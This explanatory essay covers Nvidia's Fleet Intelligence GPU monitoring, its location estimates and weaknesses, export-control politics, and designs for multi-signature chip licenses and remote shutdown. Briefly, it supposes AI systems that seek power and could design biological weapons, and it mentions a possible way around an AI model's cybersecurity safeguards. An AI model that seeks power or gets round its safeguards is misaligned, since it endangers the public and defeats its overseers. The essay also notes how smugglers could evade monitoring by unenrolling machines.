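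Nvidia now calls the service Fleet Intelligence. The customer installs an agent, a small program that runs on each server and sends data to Nvidia, and Nvidia displays the results on a dashboard. By April 2026, Nvidia (2026) had published the agent's source code under an open-source license. In May 2026, Nvidia made the service generally available for free to owners and operators of its data-center GPUs.

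According to Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale*, the agent collects each GPU's serial number, the server's public internet address, its software and firmware versions, and detailed measurements of how hard different parts of the GPU are working. Even without a location estimate, a foreign intelligence service could use this data to tell when a company was running a large AI job.

Fleet Intelligence estimates a GPU's location from message delays between the customer's machines and Nvidia's servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns*. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that it combines these delays with other technical measurements. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs* compares its accuracy to that of guessing a computer's location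 from its internet address. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, that location verification is accurate to about 20 miles at best.

Locating a chip to within 20 miles is an optimistic goal, but identifying its country is often feasible. A signal in optical fiber travels about 200 km in a millisecond, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows for at most 100 km between the chip and the server. A reply would have to arrive within 0.32 milliseconds to prove that the chip was within 20 miles (32 km) of the server, and ordinary network equipment can easily add more delay than that. Kuala Lumpur is about 2,500 km from Shenzhen, so a chip moved from Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen would need at least 25 milliseconds to answer a server in Kuala Lumpur. Moving a chip a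 short distance across a border would be much harder to detect.

Nvidia's technical documentation explains little of this. The list of collected data has no entry for location. The release notes, Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence*, mention measurements of the delay between the agent and Nvidia's servers, but list their purpose as performance monitoring and troubleshooting. A "compute zone" can group machines by location, but according to the agent's manual, Nvidia's *Usage*, it is an optional label that the customer can type in or clear, so it would not prove to an inspector where a machine is.

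The open-source code only partly makes up for this. Customers can read it to learn what data leaves the server, but not what Nvidia infers from that data.

### What the software can and cannot do

Fleet Intelligence cannot stop a chip. Nvidia describes the agent as read-only, and its manual lists no command that disables a GPU. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* points out that if Nvidia discovered smuggled GPUs in China through the service, it could not switch them off. The agent's code is public, so customers can check whether it is read-only.

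The service also includes an integrity check based on attestation. Once a day or on request, an Nvidia server compares each GPU's signed report with the expected values, and a pass or fail appears on the customer's dashboard. A GPU that fails keeps working. Nvidia's confidential-computing mode uses much the same technology, but there a GPU normally accepts no jobs until it has passed a similar check.

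Nvidia could release a version of the agent that did more than observe, and much of it runs with administrator rights. But customers also run Nvidia's driver, which controls the GPU far more directly, so the agent adds little to what Nvidia could already do through a malicious driver update.

The service has some clear weaknesses as a defense against smuggling. It monitors Hopper chips, including the H20 and H100, but can attest only the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. On any machine, the owner can stop the agent with one command or use another to "unenroll", which deletes its credentials and ends its reports. The manual suggests unenrolling when retiring a machine or fixing a login problem, but a smuggler could also do it before moving the machine.

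Nvidia would then see only that a machine had stopped reporting. The dashboard records when each agent last reported, so a sudden loss of contact with several hundred servers would be a good reason to send an inspector, though losing contact with one would mean very little. Unintentional errors can also look suspicious. One update fixed a bug that made the service report duplicate serial numbers for Nvidia's GB200 GPUs, which an investigator might have mistaken for an attempt to pass off one chip as another.

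Customers can now request an inventory report with Nvidia's digital signature. The signature would let an auditor confirm that nobody had altered the report after Nvidia produced it, but it would not prove that the customer's machines had sent accurate data, especially for older chips without attestation.

### From an option to a requirement

Fleet Intelligence is still optional for most customers, but Nvidia plans to require it for some. In early November 2026, Tom's Hardware reported in *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* that cloud providers in the region would have to join a monitoring program to qualify as official Nvidia partners. On November 30, Nvidia announced that it "will require" Fleet Intelligence for neocloud providers (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States, so that they can verify the identity and location of their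 chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security. Voltgrid News pointed out that Nvidia did not give a start date.

The announcement came during a crisis for the company. Huang had returned as chief executive a week earlier, 11 days after the board reportedly forced him to resign, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). The resignation followed reports of his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer that US authorities are investigating over chip smuggling. Huang was due to testify before Congress that week. The Commerce Department had also just begun requiring licenses for exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. The timing suggests Nvidia was responding more to political pressure than to any technical advance.

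The requirement does not apply to American neoclouds, the largest US cloud companies or ordinary businesses that run their own servers. Nvidia says the service already covers more than 100,000 GPUs and that the number is growing. One very large AI cluster contains about that many, so most of Nvidia's data-center chips are presumably not yet covered. The company will also keep visiting customers to check that chips are where they should be, which would help with machines that have stopped reporting.

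A provider subject to the requirement could still stop the agent, and its GPUs would keep working, but it would risk its relationship with Nvidia. Petrie suggested using the same kind of pressure to get a license lock onto chips already sold. If a government later wanted such a lock, Nvidia would already have a way to impose it on these customers.

Some will probably accept the monitoring willingly. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company with a regional hub in Malaysia, told Martin he worried that the new export rules would slow business with honest customers. But he said that if promising to use Fleet Intelligence helped his customers get approval for GPUs, "we're going to do it".

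### Foster's account and Huang's testimony

Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the Chip Security Act, told MIT Technology Review on November 12 that Nvidia had privately accepted that chip tracking was feasible. According to Newsroom America's summary, Foster discussed the bill's technical requirements with Nvidia's representatives, and their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm the account.

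Foster has an interest in showing that the bill is practical, so his memory of an informal conversation would be weak evidence by itself. But Nvidia's own product supports his account. The Semiconductor Industry Association questioned the feasibility of tracking in March 2026, three months after Nvidia, one of its members, confirmed that it had working location software. Less than three weeks after Foster's interview, Nvidia announced that it would require some customers to use that software. The association may have been referring to the harder task of reliably tracking every exported chip. Still, it is no longer plausible that Nvidia lacks the basic technology.

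Foster's account is consistent with Reber's denial, because Foster was describing tracking that Nvidia could introduce, while Reber denied that the chips had secret access or kill switches. Foster's account does not suggest that Nvidia's representatives also agreed to disable chips. Foster still wants to go further and plans to return to the idea of licensed chips in a 2027 bill, with a check before an advanced GPU could connect.

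Huang testified before the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, and wrote in his testimony that Nvidia had developed and deployed Fleet Intelligence "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling" (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). A year earlier, Nvidia had promoted the same service as a way to keep data centers running smoothly. The service can do both, but Nvidia changed which purpose it was willing to emphasize.

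Huang also wrote that he had come to recognize that "no company alone can stop smuggling", and that Nvidia would share information with the government. He said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them to China. The statement did not mention kill switches or Reber's arguments against them. Huang promised that the chief security officer, Reber's position when he wrote the denial, would now report directly to Huang.

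The senators wanted tighter control. In his opening statement, committee chairman Tim Scott asked whether companies could be trusted with such sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

### Does the later conduct contradict the denial?

| Nvidia's position in 2025 | Conduct by early December 2026 | Contradiction? |
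|---|---|---|
| Its chips have no kill switches | Fleet Intelligence can report on a GPU but cannot stop it | No |
| Its chips have no backdoors | Customers install the agent themselves and can read its code | No |
| Its chips have no spyware | The agent sends detailed data to Nvidia, which publishes a list of what it collects | No, if spyware means secret collection |
| Its chips have no hardware tracking technology | Software estimates the location, and newer chips sign their integrity reports with built-in keys | Not literally |
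| Monitoring should be optional and under the user's control | Nvidia will require it of neoclouds outside the United States | Yes, for those customers |

Nvidia's later conduct is therefore consistent with its factual denial but doesn't prove it, because a company with a hidden kill switch could also sell honest monitoring software.

The entry on spyware is the most awkward for Nvidia. Reber had promised software that worked "with the user's knowledge and consent", but the public first learned from Reuters, not from Nvidia's announcement, that the new software could estimate a chip's location. Early customers may have learned this in the private demonstrations. The November 2026 announcement described location verification, so newer customers should know about it.

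Consent is now the bigger problem. Reber rejected the comparison with phone tracking because phone features are optional and the user controls them. The same will soon not be true of Fleet Intelligence for a neocloud in Malaysia. Nvidia could answer that the requirement is an ordinary condition of business, like a warranty term, and that a customer who dislikes it can buy other chips. That answer is less convincing because other companies' chips are not easy substitutes for Nvidia's best ones. The requirement is still far milder than what Reber was arguing against, because a customer who doesn't comply keeps a working chip.

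### How it looks from China

The Decoder reported in December 2025 that the location technology was raising suspicion in Beijing. It also cited software experts who had told Reuters that chips could verify their location without becoming less secure.

Fleet Intelligence strengthens the CAC's 2025 claim that Nvidia's tracking technology was already mature, because Nvidia confirmed within five months that it had such technology. It does not support the CAC's claim about remote shutdown. It also does not show that any H20 left the factory with a tracking function, since the software does nothing until a customer installs it.

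The November requirement could create a more practical conflict, because "non-US Neocloud providers", read literally, includes Chinese companies that buy Nvidia's chips legally. To comply, they would have to send Nvidia the serial numbers, internet addresses and activity levels of their AI servers, a little over a year after the Chinese government accused Nvidia of selling chips that could be tracked. Nvidia did not say in its announcement whether it would exempt them.

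## Who should be able to stop a chip?

Nvidia already sets conditions for some foreign buyers (Udinmwen, 2026, *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*), but a customer who ignores them keeps a working chip. If the chip needed a license to run, someone could stop it by refusing to renew the license. That power could go to the manufacturer, a national regulator, a group of states or the owner. For exported chips, a group of states looks like the least bad choice, provided that one state's refusal is not enough to stop a chip. But this protection makes an emergency stop harder, and nobody has yet designed such a system in detail.

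### Manufacturer, regulator or owner

A manufacturer could start soonest because it already has signing keys, servers and customer records. Petrie would still rather keep manufacturers out of licensing decisions, because fear of bad publicity gives them a conflict of interest. Petrie also wants outsiders to audit and attack the lock, since manufacturers may care more about keeping costs low and customers undisturbed. The conflict of interest would mostly lead to too many approvals, but a manufacturer might also refuse too often, for example to make customers replace old chips.

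A national regulator has less reason to please customers, and it can inspect data centers. Courts and voters in its own country can hold it to account. Foreign chip owners have much weaker protection, because the regulator doesn't answer to voters in their countries.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes another option, in which the government of the country where the chip runs issues the license. Owners could then turn to their own courts. But that government would gain substantial power over its own users, and it would have no reason to stop smuggled chips that it wanted to keep.

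Owners might want their own way to lock stolen chips. In May 2022, CNN reported that Russian troops had taken farm machinery from a John Deere dealer in occupied Melitopol, Ukraine. Some of it reached Chechnya but was unusable because someone had locked it remotely. The report did not make clear whether the dealer or the manufacturer had sent the command. The lock helped the dealer against the thieves, but anyone else able to send that command could also have disabled the machinery.

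An owner who controls the lock on a chip can normally open it. Petrie and colleagues describe an exception, the "binding commitment", in which the owner sets the chips to follow certain rules for a fixed period and cannot cancel the setting. The chips can prove to others that the rules are in force. Two rivals could take turns binding a few chips at a time, so that neither had to commit everything first. If they also agreed to renew well before each period ended, a missed renewal would serve as a warning. No outsider could stop a chip under this scheme, but it would not restrict an owner who never agreed to it.

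| Who decides | What it would do best | Main danger to the owner | Main weakness as a control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Start quickly | Refusals that serve its business | Reluctance to refuse a paying customer |
| Regulator in the exporting country | Act against smuggling | Refusals for reasons of foreign policy | Pressure from its own country's companies |
| Government where the chip runs | Enforce local law | Political abuse at home | No reason to stop chips it wants to keep |
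| Several states | Respond to dangers they all recognize | A bloc that acts together against one owner | Slow or deadlocked decisions |
| Owner | Defeat thieves | None from outside | Restrains only owners who agree to it |

### A shutdown that a government ordered

Governments could still intervene if the decision were left to the manufacturer. In June 2026, the US government cut off foreign customers through an order to a vendor, although the products were two AI models rather than chips.

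On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar the AI company Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic's own non-citizen staff, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic shut off both models for all customers to be sure of complying, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). It also asked Amazon's cloud division to revoke access for "all users in all regions", as The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* reports. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

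The government was concerned about a possible way around the safeguards that limited Fable 5's use for certain cybersecurity tasks. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes that Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. The firm describes the order as the first known use of US export controls of this kind.

The Commerce Department made the decision, and Anthropic applied it more broadly than the order required. Customers had almost no notice, and American customers lost access because of an order about foreigners.

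In *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, Reiners (2026) argues that Europeans drew the wrong conclusion from this brief shutoff. He sees the shutoff as a knee-jerk response with the only tool the administration had. He adds that a government that wanted to coerce its allies has less self-destructive ways to do so than ordering its most profitable companies to stop serving them.

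That is a good argument about a total shutoff, but it is weaker for chip licenses because each license applies to only one chip. A government could cut off one ministry or company while the vendor kept its other customers. Such targeting would spare bystanders, but it would also make coercion easier.

### How many signatures should a license need?

Several states could share control by each holding a signing key. The designer chooses how many keys exist and how many signatures a license needs. Petrie suggests requiring perhaps two-thirds of the approved regulators to sign, mainly as a defense against stolen keys. Petrie and colleagues mention licenses that require signatures from any one, a majority or all of a set of governments.

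If r signers refuse, n − r remain. The chip gets no license when n − r is less than k, so the number of refusals needed to stop it is n − k + 1. By the same subtraction, the system can lose n − k keys and still issue licenses. A thief needs k keys to forge one. With five signers:

| | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals needed to stop a chip | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Keys that the signers can lose without stopping it | 4 | 2 | 0 |
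| Stolen keys needed to forge a license | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Chance that too few signers are available | About 1 in 10 billion | About 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 20 |

The last row assumes that each signer is unavailable 1% of the time, independently of the others. With k = 1, issuing fails only if all five are unavailable, with probability 0.01^5 = 10^-10. With k = 3, it fails if at least three are unavailable, with probability close to 10 × 0.01^3 × 0.99^2 ≈ 10^-5. With k = 5, it fails if any signer is unavailable, with probability 1 − 0.99^5 ≈ 0.049.

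The number of refusals needed to stop a chip and the number of stolen keys needed to forge a license always add up to n + 1, which is six here. Lowering k therefore makes wrongful shutdowns harder but forgery easier. More signers would help with both. With nine signers and k = 5, it takes five refusals to stop a chip and five stolen keys to forge a license, but the system needs nine governments willing to take part and able to protect a key.

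A failure rate of 1 in 20 would rarely stop a chip, because the chip can try again. With seven-day licenses renewed daily, it would stop only after about six failures in a row. If each day's failures were independent, the chance of that would be about 1 in 70 million. Retrying does not help if a signer stays offline for weeks or refuses on purpose, so the main danger under the k = 5 rule is deliberate refusal.

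### Protection from one state, or a stop in an emergency

With k = 1, a hostile state cannot stop anyone's chip as long as one other state is willing to sign, but an emergency stop requires all five states to refuse. With k = 5, any state can stop every chip at once by refusing to sign, whether it has discovered a real danger or wants a concession in a trade dispute.

A made-up example gives a sense of the scale. Suppose that each state has a 5% chance of wrongly refusing a particular owner and an 80% chance of refusing everyone in a real emergency, and that the states decide independently:

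| | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the owner wrongly loses the license | 1 in 3.2 million | About 1 in 860 | 23% |
| Chance that the emergency stop works | 33% | 94% | 99.97% |

A majority rule looks like a good compromise here, but only because the states decide independently, and governments often don't. If three of the five are allies, they can cut off anyone they like under the k = 3 rule, and can also keep licensing their own chips through an emergency. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* raises a similar worry about voting on the rules that chips enforce. A majority could slow down a type of chip that mainly one state used, or force a leading AI developer to share its technology. Major states would therefore probably insist on enough votes to block new rules alone. (The paper gives this number as n − k, but that would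 leave the others with exactly the k votes they need. The right number is n − k + 1.)

The k = 1 rule would also let a state cheat on an emergency stop by secretly licensing its own data centers. A state can easily show others a signature, but Petrie and Aarne point out that proving nobody signed would probably require hardware-backed evidence from every device that holds the key.

Requiring every state to sign a new restriction helps chip owners, because one objection leaves the chips as they were, but requiring every state to sign a license harms them, because one objection turns the chips off. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* therefore suggests unanimous consent for new rules but a signature from any one major state for a license. Under unanimous consent, however, the state most willing to take risks decides how strict the rules are. Smaller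 states could share a single vote as a bloc, which would give them some say without adding many more vetoes.

The same paper also considers giving every major state a veto, on the grounds that AI development could affect all of humanity. A veto would be easier to accept if it covered only chips for research and development, while chips that run finished models kept working under basic rules. One signature could then be enough for a hospital's chips, while a very large training run could need several. That seems better than requiring the same number of signatures for every chip. But it depends on preventing people from using the hospital's chips for development, which early hardware probably could not do.

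### A political objection and a global "pause button"

Ansari judges that the main objection to remote disablement is "political, not technical". Whoever can disable chips has leverage over every country that depends on them, and many states will find that unacceptable. Ansari therefore rates remote disablement as politically "speculative", the lowest rating on the survey's scale, and also considers it technically unready.

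The obvious answer is to share the power to stop a chip, but systems for doing so are at an even earlier stage. Ansari rates systems that require several parties to approve a training run as speculative too, because no prototype exists. Open questions include who chooses the signers, how they manage their keys and what happens if one doesn't respond. Researchers have studied these questions less than the hardware. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a later survey of ways to enforce international AI agreements, covers only technical feasibility and leaves out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems.

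*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* makes the most explicit proposal for a worldwide certifier, the "Compute Pause Button". A national regulator or treaty body would license a limited budget of computation for each chip. Renewal could be automatic in normal times, but the authority could refuse it if the chip had been moved to a prohibited country, was linked to a banned user or fell under new export controls. In a crisis, the authority could stop renewals much more widely to halt large training runs.

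Some of these grounds for refusal would make it hard for a treaty body to appear neutral. Export controls are usually the policy of one country or a few allies, and a body that enforced them would look to China like an arm of the US government. The budget also affects more than the dangerous training it is meant to stop, because a chip that has used up its budget stops all work, including work for a hospital.

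The proposal is modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and its counterpart for chemical weapons. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which 191 states have joined, the IAEA inspects nuclear sites and can report violations to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. The proposal acknowledges that this system has struggled with North Korea, which announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003.

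One important difference, Ansari notes, is that the IAEA works with the consent of its members and cannot remotely disable a nuclear plant on its own authority. Deadlock would also have a different effect. Each of the Security Council's five permanent members can veto sanctions, so an accused state needs only one protector among them, much as a chip needs only one signer when k = 1. A reactor keeps running if the Council is deadlocked, whereas chips would stop if the licensing body needed a majority to renew and could not reach one.

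A smaller group might find it easier to agree. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement among a group of states that includes all the makers of the latest AI chips. These states could require that chips run only with a continuing supply of signed certificates, and that several parties approve the largest training runs. They could also sell less trusted countries chips with limited networking, which would be hard to connect into a cluster large enough for such runs. Buyers of those chips would not depend on anyone's continued approval. But Ansari reports that developers are learning to train models over much slower connections, so the networking limit may become less effective.

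### What a foreign buyer could ask for

In June 2026 the European Union joined Pax Silica, a US initiative to build an alliance around the AI supply chain. According to Reiners, when Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital policy official, went to Washington to sign, his main request was guaranteed access to advanced American chips and models. He came back without even an informal guarantee. Reiners thinks the United States should give a guarantee, because fear of a kill switch is pushing Europe toward other suppliers.

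A contract with the manufacturer would be easier to get but would protect less. It could promise renewals, advance notice and compensation, which would help if the manufacturer refused for commercial reasons. It could not stop a government from ordering the manufacturer to refuse, as Commerce ordered Anthropic. To protect against such an order, the buyer would need a commitment from the government, preferably in a law or treaty, though a later government might break it.

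A right to appeal does an owner little good if the chip stops before anyone hears the case. With seven-day licenses renewed daily, an owner would have six or seven days after a refusal, which is too short for most courts and for a hospital that has to move its systems elsewhere. A certifier could instead send a final 90-day license with written reasons, and keep faster refusals for emergencies. A smuggler given the same 90 days could use the chip for about 5% of its five-year life, so the certifier might offer the final license only to owners who let inspectors in. The appeal body would also need its own signing key so that an owner who won would not have to wait for the certifier to obey the ruling.

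For critical uses, the buyer's own government could be one of the signers under a k = 1 rule. No foreign state could then turn off the chips that the country's hospitals rely on. But the government could use the same key to license its army's chips, or smuggled ones, so the exporting state would probably accept this only for a small number of chips at sites it could inspect. Another option is to approve some programs permanently, as in a baseline ruleset.

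Many hospitals would rent computing power from a cloud company rather than own chips. If another customer of that company broke the rules, refusing licenses for the shared chips would also hurt the hospital. Ordering the cloud company to suspend the offending customer would be more precise and would require no lock in the chip.

### Should anyone have this power?

The main argument for a central authority is that some dangers leave no time to negotiate. Petrie gives the example of a leading AI company discovering that a common way of developing AI produces systems that seek power and can design biological weapons. If licenses lasted only a short time, a single authority could stop such work everywhere within days, without first finding every data center. Petrie and colleagues add that punishment may not deter terrorists, who may be indifferent to it, or powerful states, which can resist it.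 A single authority also makes it clear who is responsible for a bad decision.

Opponents can reply that the authority would keep its power after the emergency passed. Ansari warns that large AI companies could influence the authority to hold back smaller rivals, academic research or open-source projects, and that authoritarian governments could abuse its power. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests legal or even constitutional limits, and would keep the locks off personal devices. These limits would help in countries where courts can overrule the government, but abuse is most likely in countries where courts lack that power.

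States might also keep an agreement without any off-switch, if each could quickly detect cheating by the other. The same paper tests this with a simple model of two rival states. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each of them. If one breaks it, an AI race begins, with a 10% chance of a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing. Winning the race is worth 1.5 and losing it is worth 0. If the state that cheats first has a probability p of winning when no catastrophe occurs, it can expect

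1.5 × 0.9 × p = 1.35p.

Cheating is worthwhile only if this is more than 1, which requires p to be above about 0.74. Quick detection would let the other side respond at once, which would keep p near 0.5 and make cheating worth only about 0.68. The threshold for p is sensitive to how much the states want to win, and falls to 0.56 if winning is worth 2.

The model supports using inspections and signed records rather than a remote off-switch, at least between two states that can watch each other closely. But if an agreement based on inspections and records collapsed, both sides would have large numbers of unrestricted chips ready for a dangerous race. A lock would not permanently prevent a collapse, because a state able to make chips could gradually leave the agreement by producing chips without the lock, as Petrie and colleagues note.

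The model also does not cover thieves and smugglers, who are not party to any agreement. Theft and smuggling are the best reason to have a lock, but they do not justify giving a certifier control over every chip. Governments could require licenses only for exported chips at high risk of theft or diversion, and rely on inspections and ordinary law for owners they can find.
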